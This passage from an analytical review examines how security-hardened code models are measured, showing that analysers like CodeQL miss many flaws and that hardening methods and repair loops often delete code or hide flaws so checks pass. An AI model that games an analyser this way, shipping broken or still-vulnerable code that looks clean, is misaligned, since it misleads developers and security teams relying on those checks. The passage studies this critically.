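The text gives a total of 44 programs, but every row of the original table adds up to 42. The difference matters little, because even if the other two programs were vulnerable and CodeQL had flagged both, it would have found only four of 23 vulnerable programs.

CodeQL's recall in the sample was 10 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for Bearer and 14 per cent for Bandit. The paper's introduction gives a milder figure, that CodeQL can miss more than 20 per cent of vulnerabilities. The sample had only 21 vulnerable programs, so the estimates are rough, and CodeQL's true recall on such code could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30 per cent, which is low even at the top of the range. CodeQL rated 95 per cent of the sample as secure, while human reviewers found that half was.

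Using all three analysers would have helped, but not enough. Together they flagged between 9 and 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs, depending on how much their alerts overlap, and between 6 and 8 of the secure ones.

The result depends on what the readers counted as vulnerable. Another program in the same study takes a folder name as a parameter, creates the folder, and writes a few files of random digits into it. Dai and colleagues count this as path traversal because the function does not check the name. By default, CodeQL treats a function's caller as trustworthy, and the task did require files in a folder of the caller's choice. If the readers applied the same standard to the SVEN sample, some of CodeQL's 19 misses are disagreements about who might call the function. CodeQL's assumption can still be wrong, because developers do paste generated functions into web applications, where the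 caller may pass along whatever a visitor typed.

### A weak analyser or a trained blind spot

CodeQL may have found so little in SVEN's output because it is poor at detecting flaws in this kind of code, whoever writes it, or because training moved the model towards flaws that CodeQL cannot detect. Only the second effect would inflate SVEN's measured gain in percentage points.

The base models' scores suggest that CodeQL is a weak analyser. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both scored 99.0 per cent by CodeQL on BigCodeBench, and 98.9 and 99.5 per cent respectively on SecCodePLT+. Bearer scored the same code at between 64 and 75 per cent. These models had not been hardened, so a security method cannot have taught them to avoid CodeQL's alerts. Static analysers also miss many flaws in human-written code. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* reports that six analysers missed between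 47 and 80 per cent of 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 C projects.

CodeQL does not always flag so few answers on such tasks, though. Yan and Yao ran it on the base model's answers to 274 questions from SecCodePLT, the parent of SecCodePLT+, and it flagged 113 of them, or 41 per cent. If SecCodePLT+ contains the same questions, those alerts alone would lower a similar model's score to about 91 per cent, well below the near-perfect scores that Dai and colleagues obtained. The two studies used different models, and Yan and Yao chose weaknesses for which good CodeQL queries exist. The studies may also have used different versions of the questions, query suites or settings for untrusted input. Any claim about CodeQL's recall on generated code therefore applies only to the configuration and tasks tested.

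The hand check cannot separate the two explanations because it covers only the hardened model, and so gives CodeQL's recall after training but not before. Having the same people read a matching sample from plain Mistral would have settled the question for this case. If CodeQL had found, say, three out of 30 vulnerable programs in that sample, its recall would have been the same 10 per cent, and SVEN's training would not explain the low figure. Finding 15 out of 30 would have pointed strongly to a drop caused by training. SVEN is also unlikely to have learned a blind spot from CodeQL, because people selected its training pairs.

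### Language models as judges

The two language models flagged nearly all the vulnerable programs, but also most of the secure ones. Llama3.3-70B flagged all 21 of each, so its results could not distinguish secure programs from vulnerable ones. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs and 18 of the 21 secure ones. In one case it reported that a program leaked sensitive information through its logs, although the program did no logging.

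Dai and colleagues describe the language-model judges' false positive rate as nearly 50 per cent, but this is the share of false alarms among all sampled programs. The rate is usually calculated among secure programs only, which gives 86 per cent for Qwen and 100 per cent for Llama. Because of the false positives, Dai and colleagues left the language models out of their combined security score.

If error rates are constant, the share of a true gain that a judge detects is its recall minus its false positive rate. This share is about 10% for both Qwen (20/21 − 18/21) and CodeQL (2/21 − 0), so they are equally bad at detecting a change in security even though they disagree completely about its level. A true improvement of 20 percentage points would show up as about two points with either of them, three with Bearer, one with Bandit and none with Llama.

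These were open models from 2024, asked to find vulnerabilities without examples. Other results are more encouraging. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work by Khare and colleagues in which language models were better than CodeQL at detecting some weaknesses, including path traversal and command injection. In a small test, the GPT-5.1 judge used by Lunghi and colleagues also matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other.

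A reviewing model's findings also depend on what it is told. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes a program that should redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. It checks the address with a text pattern that `https://example.com@evil.com` may get past. A browser would open evil.com, because it treats everything before the `@` as a user name. GPT-4o often offered this program as secure, and the static analysers did not flag it. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks", GPT-4o found the flaw and fixed it.

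A benchmark with a CWE label for every task could give a judge that kind of hint. The hint may also lead the judge to report the named flaw where it is absent, so the judge still needs checking against human-labelled programs, including enough secure ones to expose a judge like Llama.

### A manual review of 1,080 programs

Firouzi and Ghafari also checked a much larger set of programs by hand, from a model without any security training. They reused programs that Bruni and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o, which wrote, criticised and then revised each one. They kept the 108 Python tasks about weaknesses on MITRE's top 25 list, with ten programs for each task. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs. Another independently read one program per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

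They found that 61 per cent of the programs were secure. Semgrep's alerts implied 60 per cent and CodeQL's 80 per cent. Semgrep's figure looks almost exactly right, but only because its errors cancel out:

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable. By these figures, Semgrep missed roughly 190 of about 420 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged roughly 210 secure ones. CodeQL missed about 280 and wrongly flagged about 70.

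The paper reports that Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' labels for 65 per cent of the programs and CodeQL's for 61 per cent. These percentages are inconsistent with the paper's recall and precision figures, which imply about 63 per cent for Semgrep and 68 per cent for CodeQL, putting CodeQL ahead. Even an analyser that never raised an alert would have matched the labels for 61 per cent of the programs, because that share of them was secure.

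CodeQL and Semgrep would have measured an improvement about equally well. Recall exceeds the false positive rate by roughly 23 points for CodeQL and 22 for Semgrep, so a true gain of 20 points would appear as a gain of between four and five points with either tool. Their estimates of the level of security differ by 20 points, but this would hardly affect the comparison between a base model and a hardened one, as long as hardening left the tools' error rates unchanged.

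CodeQL's recall of 34 per cent is well above the 10 per cent in the SVEN sample. The two samples differ in almost every other respect besides SVEN's training, so we cannot attribute the gap to that training. Some of the tasks come from SecurityEval, which according to Dai and colleagues draws on MITRE's own example code, and analysers' rules probably cover textbook examples better than ordinary functions. The labels also follow different standards. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked only for the weakness each task targeted, so a program they called secure may contain others, and some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The model's self-criticism may have removed the more obvious flaws before either tool scanned the code, which would lower both tools' recall.

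### Why analysers disagree

People write an analyser's rules one by one, and each analyser has a different set. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) notes that this takes much manual work and limits coverage of new or changing types of flaw. CodeQL does not cover the whole CWE list, and a rule for one entry may catch only some versions of the mistake. *CWEval* (2025) gives an example similar to the redirect program, involving a CodeQL rule for incomplete checks of web addresses. The rule looks for particular ways of testing the text, such as Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged one secure program.

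A hardened model could get past this rule with small edits, but the example is no evidence that SVEN, SafeCoder or any other method has taught a model to do so.

Analysers also have different thresholds for raising an alert. Bandit flags Python's ordinary random-number functions, at low severity, because an attacker may be able to predict their output. That warning makes sense for a password generator, but the same call is harmless in the program that writes random digits to files, because nobody needs to keep the digits secret. A researcher who counts every Bandit finding will call that program insecure, but may not if they count only findings of medium severity or above. The choice between CodeQL's default and extended suites has a similar effect.

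Results also depend on which alerts count. Pearce and colleagues counted only alerts about the weakness that a scenario was designed to test. BigCodeBench has no CWE labels, so any security alert makes a program insecure. A tool with many rules looks much stricter under the second policy, which may explain part of the gap between Bearer and CodeQL. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, argue that because studies use different datasets and analysers, the gains they report are not comparable.

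Combining analysers finds more vulnerabilities, but the tools miss many of the same ones. If the "both tools agree" row in Firouzi and Ghafari's results counts programs that both tools flagged, CodeQL and Semgrep together found 58 per cent of the vulnerable programs. This was only four percentage points more than Semgrep alone, because Semgrep also caught nearly everything CodeQL caught. Two tools with the same recalls but unrelated errors would have found about 70 per cent. In the study of C projects, combining analysers reduced the share of missed vulnerabilities to between 30 and 69 per cent, but raised the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points.

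The results also depend on how researchers combine human review with tools. Firouzi and Ghafari found that eight of the nine 2025 papers they surveyed on secure code generation used static analysers. In one of them, Tony and colleagues reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL by hand and discarded the false ones. This improves precision but cannot find a flaw that neither tool reported, because nobody reads the programs without alerts. Gong and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it, which can recover missed flaws but keeps every false alarm.

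### Evidence on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers the latest flagship models at the time, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. Across all models and tasks tested, 55 per cent of the programs were secure according to the analyser Veracode sells, the only one used. The true share could be lower if this analyser misses flaws as CodeQL does, or higher if it raises as many false alarms as Semgrep did.

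*SecureVibeBench* (2026) has a stronger set-up. It gives coding agents 105 tasks in large C and C++ projects, recreating situations in which developers introduced real vulnerabilities, and checks the results both with static analysis and by running the code. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best agent produced correct and secure solutions for 25 of the 105 tasks (23.8 per cent). Because this figure combines functional and security failures, it cannot be compared with Veracode's 55 per cent, and it does not give the recall of the static check alone.

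## How much of the code counted as secure does not work?

An analyser looks for dangerous code, so a program with almost no code raises no alert. If a hardened model replaces the body of `show_user` with `return None`, no query reaches the database, and CodeQL finds no path to report. The function indeed has no injection flaw, but it no longer looks up users either.

Dai and colleagues found a real case of this when they asked DeepSeek-Coder for the program, mentioned earlier, that writes random digits to files in a folder. The base model's version passed every unit test, but the researchers counted its use of the folder name as path traversal. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the function's opening line, which any security check would pass.

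Researchers usually discard programs that do not compile, but in Python this removes little more than programs with syntax errors. A call to a method that doesn't exist fails only when the code runs. In their January 2026 audit, Tessa and colleagues describe a function from PromSec that should read a form field from a web request but called `request.get`, a method the request object did not have. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified the function as secure, but it crashed in the test.

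Scoring security and function on different tasks hides such cases. SVEN and SafeCoder took their functional scores from benchmarks such as HumanEval, whose short problems rarely give a model the chance to write a vulnerability. The scenarios they used to test security had no unit tests. If 90 per cent of a set of programs raise no alert and 40 per cent of the same set work, at least 30 per cent must do both. The two figures give no such minimum when they come from different tasks, so a model could keep its HumanEval score even if none of the functions it wrote for using a database or a shell worked.

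### Secure-pass@k

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, proposed a measure that requires both properties of the same program. It adapts pass@k, the usual estimate of the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes its tests:

```text
secure-pass@k = average over prompts of [ 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k) ]
```

Here n is the number of programs generated for a prompt, s is the number that are secure and pass every test, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n include none that are both secure and working.

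Suppose a base model writes ten programs for one prompt. Seven work, six raise no alert, and four do both. Secure-pass@1 is 1 − 6/10, or 40 per cent. For k = 3, the fraction is 20/120, so secure-pass@3 is 83 per cent. Now suppose that hardening breaks the three programs that worked but had a flaw, and that their alerts disappear:

| | Base model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs without an alert | 60% | 90% |
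| Programs that pass their tests | 70% | 40% |
| Secure-pass@1 | 40% | 40% |
| Working programs without an alert | 57% | 100% |

The share of programs without an alert has risen by 30 points, but a user is no more likely to get a program that is both secure and working. The last row shows a second measure from Fu and colleagues, secure@1_pass, which is the chance that a working program is secure. This measure suits a developer who tests every program before using it. Comparing models also requires the pass rate, because here secure@1_pass reached 100 per cent even though no program was repaired.

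Both measures still depend on the analyser, because "secure" in the CodeGuard+ benchmark means only that static analysis found nothing.

### What happened to SVEN's gain

The CodeGuard+ benchmark reuses prompts from SecurityEval and from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues. Many were too vague to test. One prompt was for a web page that would "unsubscribe" an email address, but it didn't define "unsubscribe". Fu and colleagues rewrote it to specify deleting the address from a table of users, and replaced a database that needs a server with one stored in a file.

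On these prompts, SVEN's prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from about 54 to 72 per cent. Secure-pass@1, which also requires the code to work, rose only from 26 to 29 per cent, about a sixth as many percentage points.

The prefix also lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by about seven points. Together, these figures imply that the share of programs that worked but had a detected flaw fell by about ten points. On balance, three of those points went to programs that were secure and worked, and seven to programs that failed their tests. The rest of the 18-point rise in the security rate presumably comes from programs that were already broken, where removing a flaw has no practical benefit, and from the way the rate leaves out duplicates and code that doesn't compile.

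The method used to choose tokens mattered more than SVEN's prefix. Fu and colleagues first used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely next tokens. When they switched to beam sampling, which develops several candidate programs side by side, the base model's secure-pass@1 rose from 26 to 34 per cent. Adding SVEN's prefix raised it by another 2.5 points.

The paper's own method, also called CodeGuard+, makes the model include certain text in the program, such as a check on an array index before its use. This took the base model to 51 per cent, so making code secure does not have to stop it working. But a person wrote the constraints, knowing which weakness each prompt might trigger, and SVEN has no such help. The results are also from 2024 and for a small model.

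### Working programs that broke

Dai and colleagues compared the base model's and the hardened model's answers to each task. They first looked at working programs that the analysers flagged as flawed. Across the 21 combinations of method and model, an average of 21 per cent of these programs on BigCodeBench became free of alerts and stopped working. The paper gives this average as 9.97 per cent, which doesn't match the column above it. The highest figure, 80 per cent for StarCoder with CodeGuard+, may rest on as few as five programs.

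An average of 49 per cent of the base models' programs that were already secure and working also stopped working, while still raising no alert. The percentages for DeepSeek-Coder correspond to SVEN breaking 132 of 222 such programs, and 69 of 146 vulnerable programs while removing their alerts. Much of the lost function therefore brought no gain in security. Some of the loss may again be due to chance, since the study does not include a second run of the base model.

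The researchers then read the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had gone from vulnerable and working to alert-free and broken, and sorted them by what had gone wrong. Converted from percentages to programs, the results are:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerable code | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Wrote nonsense | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Did something other than the task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
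| Still had a flaw that the analysers missed | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

Removal accounts for 75 per cent of the programs that broke under SVEN, 60 per cent under SafeCoder and 92 per cent under PromSec. The table covers one model on one benchmark, and SafeCoder's column contains only 20 programs.

The effect on secure-pass@1 is clearest for PromSec with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Bearer and Bandit both measured a gain of about nine points on BigCodeBench, but the share of tasks on which the model passed every test fell from 51 to 32 per cent, and secure-pass@1 fell from 32 to 24 per cent. PromSec would have looked successful on secure@1_pass, the secure share of working programs, which rose from 63 to 77 per cent.

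Not every method lowered the joint score. CodeGuard+ raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral, and SafeCoder left it about the same for Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-4o's score fell from 38 to 36 per cent with PromSec, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Secure-pass@1 gives no credit for a program that fails a single test, which Dai and colleagues consider too strict, since a developer can often fix such a program in a minute. They propose a softer score, SAFE:

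```text
SAFE@1 = average over tasks of [ secure · (e^p − 1) / (e − 1) ]
```

Here p is the share of tests passed, and "secure" is 1 if no analyser raises an alert and 0 otherwise. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38. Even with this partial credit, PromSec lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 0.44 to 0.38, so programs that fail only one test do not explain all of the loss.

Almost no method improved either score on SecCodePLT+, but this is weaker evidence about the methods because even GPT-4o passed every test on only 8.7 per cent of the tasks, which leaves few working programs to compare. Dai and colleagues had a language model propose test inputs and recorded the reference solution's outputs. A correct program that returns its answer in a slightly different form can fail these tests.

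Prompting for security can also break code. *RealSec-bench* (2026) tested five language models on tasks from real code repositories and found that adding general security guidelines to the prompt often led to code that did not compile, and did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities. DuoSteer's correctness vector was an attempt to avoid similar failures.

### PromSec's loop

PromSec's design helps explain its high rate of removed code. Nazzal and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a way to revise the prompt rather than train the code model. PromSec prompts a model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo to write a program, then scans the result with Bandit for Python or SpotBugs for Java. If the scanner reports a weakness, PromSec turns the program into graphs of its syntax, order of execution and data flow, and a separate neural network edits the graphs to remove the weakness. The language model then writes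 a new prompt describing the repaired code and generates the next program from that prompt. The loop ends when the scanner finds no weaknesses or after a set number of rounds.

Nothing in this loop checks the program against the original request. The request exists only in the prompt, which PromSec rewrites from the code in every round, so a requirement dropped in one round is permanently lost. Tessa and colleagues describe a task that asks for a function called `create_private_key`. PromSec's final program generates a 2,048-bit RSA key, which is a sound choice, but prints the private key to the screen, which risks exposing it. The program contains no function called `create_private_key`, so the test failed before it could check anything.

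PromSec's own reported results were much better. According to the audit, the repaired programs' graphs were 89 per cent similar to those of the originals, and all 20 programs passed fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. But 20 programs is a small sample, and two programs can have similar graphs even if one lacks the function that other code needs to call.

### The January 2026 audit

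Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on 67 Python tasks from CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose unit tests check both functionality and security. They counted empty answers and refusals as failures, so the table gives percentages of all 670 expected programs, ten per task.

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced any code | 79.4 | 73.4 | 100 |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
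| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Passed all unit tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Ran but failed a test | 27.6 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Could not run correctly | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

When the researchers reworded the prompts, the share of programs that passed all unit tests fell to between 1.3 and 4.8 per cent.

The headline claim that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times comes from dividing the CodeQL row by the unit-test row. For SafeCoder, 64.8 divided by 3.0 is 21.6. But CodeQL checks only security, while code passes the unit tests only if it is secure and also works, so the ratio would be high even for a perfect analyser. For example, CodeGen-2.7B, one of SVEN's base models, solves 14 per cent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt. If all its code were secure and 14 per cent of it worked, this calculation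 would show a perfect analyser overestimating security by about seven times.

The audit's main results also include no base models. If CodeLlama without SafeCoder had passed 2 per cent of these tests, SafeCoder would look helpful, but if it had passed 10 per cent, SafeCoder would look harmful. SafeCoder's 3.0 per cent amounts to 20 programs, which could all be answers to the same two tasks.

The abstract describes 37 to 60 per cent of the "secure" outputs as non-functional. In the table, these are percentages of all expected programs, including the ones CodeQL flagged and the ones the model never wrote.

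Tessa and colleagues also report a consensus rate, which they define as the share of programs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. It is 7.0 per cent for SVEN, 10.2 for SafeCoder and 15.5 for PromSec. All three exceed the unit-test rates of 5.8, 3.0 and 13.3, which is impossible because every program in the consensus group must also have passed the unit tests. The calculation most likely left out the unit tests, since the rates for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match GPT-4o's. The unit-test rates are therefore the better figures to quote.

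GPT-4o's low ratings are weak evidence that CodeQL missed flaws, though they appear to support the unit tests. The researchers checked only a random subset of GPT-4o's judgements by hand, and the two language models Dai and colleagues tried as judges flagged nearly every secure program as insecure.

Some programs may also have failed because of the tests themselves. SVEN's login-token function, described earlier, used `cPickle` because the prompt asked for it. The test supplies a signed token in JSON, which `cPickle` cannot read, so the function raised an error. The function is still dangerous, but it failed for an unrelated reason. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), which describes CodeSecEval, reports that every reference solution passes its tests and that each insecure version fails at least one security test. Its annotators left out five SecurityEval tasks because each allowed several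 quite different secure solutions. The `cPickle` task is only one example of a mismatch between a program and its test, so it can't show how common such mismatches are.

No correction of these points has appeared. In their June 2026 position paper, Tessa and colleagues still cite the audit as a preprint. They do not repeat the figure of 7 to 21 times, and they present it as a hypothesis that models score well by writing stubs and empty functions.

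### Broken code and missed flaws

The audit's figures still allow a rough split of the programs that CodeQL passed. CodeQL flagged 13.1 per cent of SVEN's expected programs. If all of these were among the 46.0 per cent that could not run, then 32.9 per cent were both broken and free of alerts. If none were, the figure is the full 46.0. The same reasoning gives a range for each group, as a share of the programs without a CodeQL alert:

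| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not run correctly | 50–69% | 44–57% | 59–61% |
| Ran but failed a test | 22–42% | 38–52% | 26–27% |
| Passed all unit tests | at most 9% | at most 5% | at most 14% |

Programs that run but contain flaws CodeQL missed can only be in the middle row, so they make up at most 42 per cent of the programs CodeQL passed for SVEN, 52 per cent for SafeCoder and 27 per cent for PromSec. The true shares are probably lower, because this row also includes secure programs that gave a wrong answer, and the audit does not separate the two. For SVEN and PromSec, broken code accounts for more of the gap than missed flaws do, whatever is assumed about the flagged programs. For SafeCoder, either could account for more.

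A program can also be both broken and vulnerable, like SVEN's `cPickle` function, and a developer who fixes the crash may keep the flaw. Dai and colleagues classed only eight of the 183 broken programs they read as missed flaws, which suggests that such cases are uncommon among programs that lost their alerts and stopped working. They did not read programs that still worked, where a missed flaw does the most harm.

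A hardened model can produce broken code that the hardening did not cause. In the CodeGuard+ results, the gap between the security rate and secure-pass@1 was about 43 points with SVEN's prefix and 28 points without it, so roughly two thirds of the gap existed before hardening.

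## Do a hardened model and a pipeline check miss the same flaws?

A company that uses a hardened model can still run its code through a gate, an automatic check that blocks code when an analyser raises an alert. If the gate runs CodeQL, and CodeQL also helped to train the model, the flaws left in the model's code may be mostly ones that the gate cannot detect.

### What an alert does on GitHub

On GitHub, developers propose a change as a pull request, which other people can review before merging it into the main code. GitHub's *About setup types for code scanning* describes the simplest configuration, default setup, in which CodeQL scans a pull request when someone opens it and after each later change. It also scans the main code after every change and once a week. It skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies in which outside contributors usually work.

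An alert does not necessarily stop a change from being merged. According to GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*, a new alert appears as a note beside the changed line. By default, the check fails only if an alert has a severity of error, critical or high. Anyone with write permission can dismiss an alert after choosing a reason, such as that the code is used only for testing.

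An administrator can turn the scan into a gate by adding the rule described in GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*. The rule blocks merging if CodeQL has found an alert of a chosen severity, is still running or is not configured. GitHub offers several thresholds for security alerts, from critical ones only to all of them. A study that counts every alert is therefore stricter than a gate set to block only the more severe ones, even when both use the same version of CodeQL.

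For the rule to block a change, every line that the alert identifies must also be part of the pull request. Suppose a project already contains a function that puts its parameter into an SQL query, and a model adds a web page that passes a visitor's text to that function. The new page makes the old function exploitable, but the alert may point to the old line, and then the rule would not block the change.

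A gate can detect more than a benchmark in one respect, because it scans the whole project. CodeQL may flag a function that it would pass in isolation if the project also contains a web page that sends the function untrusted data. The command-line version of `show_user` would probably still pass. GitHub lets users of default setup widen the range of untrusted sources, but so far only for Java, Kotlin and C#.

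### Agents that scan their own code

Since October 2025, Copilot's coding agent, which prepares whole pull requests, has scanned its own code before handing it over. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent runs CodeQL, checks new dependencies for known vulnerabilities, searches for exposed passwords and keys, and requests a review from Copilot. If any of these steps finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it.

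The checks are free and on by default, but administrators can switch them off, for instance if CodeQL takes too long (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI Codex (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

CodeQL also checks repairs. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes how a developer assigns an alert to Copilot, which writes a fix, reruns CodeQL to confirm that the fix works, and opens a draft pull request. If the edit leaves the flaw in place but stops CodeQL from detecting it, the rerun will still confirm the fix. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns more generally that static analysis can reward superficial rewrites of this kind.

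An agent can also break a program to satisfy an alert. In one benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used, each task required a server that accepts connections from outside, and Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The models removed that setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first.

CodeQL may therefore scan for the same flaw when researchers filter the training data, when the agent checks its work, and when the pull request arrives. If the code, rules and settings are the same, CodeQL gives the same result each time, so repeating the scan adds no further chance of catching the flaw. Review by a person or a language model is a different kind of check. GitHub does not allow Copilot's agent to approve or merge its own pull requests.

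### When two checks fail together

The chance that a flaw gets past two checks is:

```text
P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses | first misses)
```

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose each check misses half of all flaws. If their misses are independent, the second check also misses half of the flaws that pass the first, so 25 per cent get through. If the second check repeats the first exactly, it misses every flaw that the first missed, so 50 per cent get through.

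Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. The method depends on the programs rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests.

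Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times. One of the programs from Virginia failed on only 0.23 per cent of all tests, but on 35 per cent of the tests that one program from California failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision the task required. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a weak grasp of numerical analysis rather than to the specification. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such shared failures.

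*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. So two checks can be worth having even when their failures are correlated, though they protect less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

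This evidence is about programs, not analysers, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend even to other programming tasks. But their students shared little more than a specification, while a model trained on CodeQL's labels and a pipeline check that runs CodeQL both depend on CodeQL's rules. That gives more reason to expect them to miss the same flaws.

### One hundred programs behind a gate

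In the earlier example, 40 of the base model's 100 programs were vulnerable and the analyser detected half of them. Suppose a gate runs the same analyser and discards every program it flags. The last row of the table shows the result if the gate still missed only half of the hardened model's vulnerable programs, as it did for the base model.

| | Base model | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
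| Programs blocked | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Programs shipped | 80 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Flawed programs shipped | 20 | 20 | 26 | 11 |
| Flawed share of shipped programs | 25% | 20% | 27% | 11% |
| Flawed programs shipped if the gate missed half | 20 | 11 | 14 | 6.5 |

In Case A, hardening removes 90 per cent of the alerts but does not reduce the number of flawed programs shipped, because the gate would have blocked the 18 repaired programs anyway. The company ships 18 additional secure programs, which lowers the flawed share of shipped programs from 25 to 20 per cent. In Case B, where training hid six flaws from the analyser, the gate lets through six more flawed programs. The number of flawed programs shipped falls only in Case C, where training also repaired flaws that the analyser can't see.

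The change in the number of flawed programs that pass the gate equals the error in the measured improvement, because both are the number of flawed programs the analyser misses after training minus the number it missed before. In Case B, the analyser overstated the improvement by six points, and six more flawed programs per hundred now pass the gate. In Case C, it understated the improvement by nine points, and nine fewer per hundred pass.

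Alerts also become a poorer guide to the flaws that remain. With the base model, the gate misses one flawed program for every one it blocks, while in Case A it misses ten for every one it blocks. A security team that sees only two alerts in a hundred programs could easily conclude that the code is much safer than it is.

A developer or an agent will often repair a blocked program instead of discarding it. If every repair actually fixes the flaw, the base model and Case A both lead to 100 shipped programs, 20 of them flawed, so hardening only saves 18 repairs.

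But some repairs may remove the alert without fixing the flaw. In Lunghi and colleagues' results, up to about 30 per cent of the programs that still worked after their alerts disappeared were insecure. At that rate, six of the base model's 20 repairs would fail, and it would ship 26 flawed programs. The model in Case A needs only two repairs and would ship 20 or 21. Hardening can therefore reduce shipped flaws even behind a shared gate, because fewer programs need a repair that might fail. Case B loses this advantage because training has already hidden as many flaws from the analyser as the repairs would have.

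### Recall before and after a repair loop

No published study appears to have measured a pipeline check's recall on both a base model's code and the hardened model's code. The claim that training with CodeQL makes CodeQL a weaker check is therefore an inference from how the training works. It is most plausible for DuoSteer and for the pairs that SafeCoder selected with CodeQL. It is less plausible for SVEN, which used hand-picked pairs, though a model trained on such pairs may still mainly learn to fix the flaws that analysers detect most easily.

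The closest evidence comes from Lunghi and colleagues' repair loops, which resemble the way GitHub's agents check their own code. In the study's published figures, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote 53 working programs for the 73 RiskyPy tasks without guidance. GPT-5.1, the judge, rated 30 of these insecure. Semgrep and Bandit flagged 24 of the 30, so a gate made of the two analysers would have let the other six through.

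The researchers then used the FDSP repair loop with Semgrep as its analyser. Now 34 programs worked and neither analyser flagged any of them, but the judge considered 14 insecure:

| Working programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Without guidance | With FDSP (Semgrep) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 30 | 14 |
| Insecure and flagged | 24 | 0 |
| Insecure and passing the gate | 6 | 14 |
| Secure and passing the gate | 7 | 20 |
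| Recall | 80% | 0% |

The loop halved the number of insecure programs but more than doubled the number of insecure programs that would have passed the gate. The number of secure programs that would have passed rose by a larger factor, so the insecure share of passing programs fell slightly, from 46 to 41 per cent. This is a mixture of Cases A and B. The loop may have disguised some flaws, but it could also have removed a detectable flaw, or a false alarm, from a program with another flaw that the analysers never detected.

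The pattern also appears with the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Across three runs, about 20 insecure working programs would have passed the gate when the model had no guidance, and at least 41 when it had the same version of FDSP. For both Qwen models, the number of such programs rose with Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP. PromSec left Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with a single working program, which the judge considered secure. The published percentages are not enough to tell whether the number of insecure working programs passing the gate rose for DeepSeek, which handled the repairs better.

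These counts rely on the same imperfect judge as before. A repair loop also shows the model the alert, whereas a hardened model has only its training. The results make a drop in recall after training more plausible but are little help in estimating its size.

### CodeQL on known vulnerabilities

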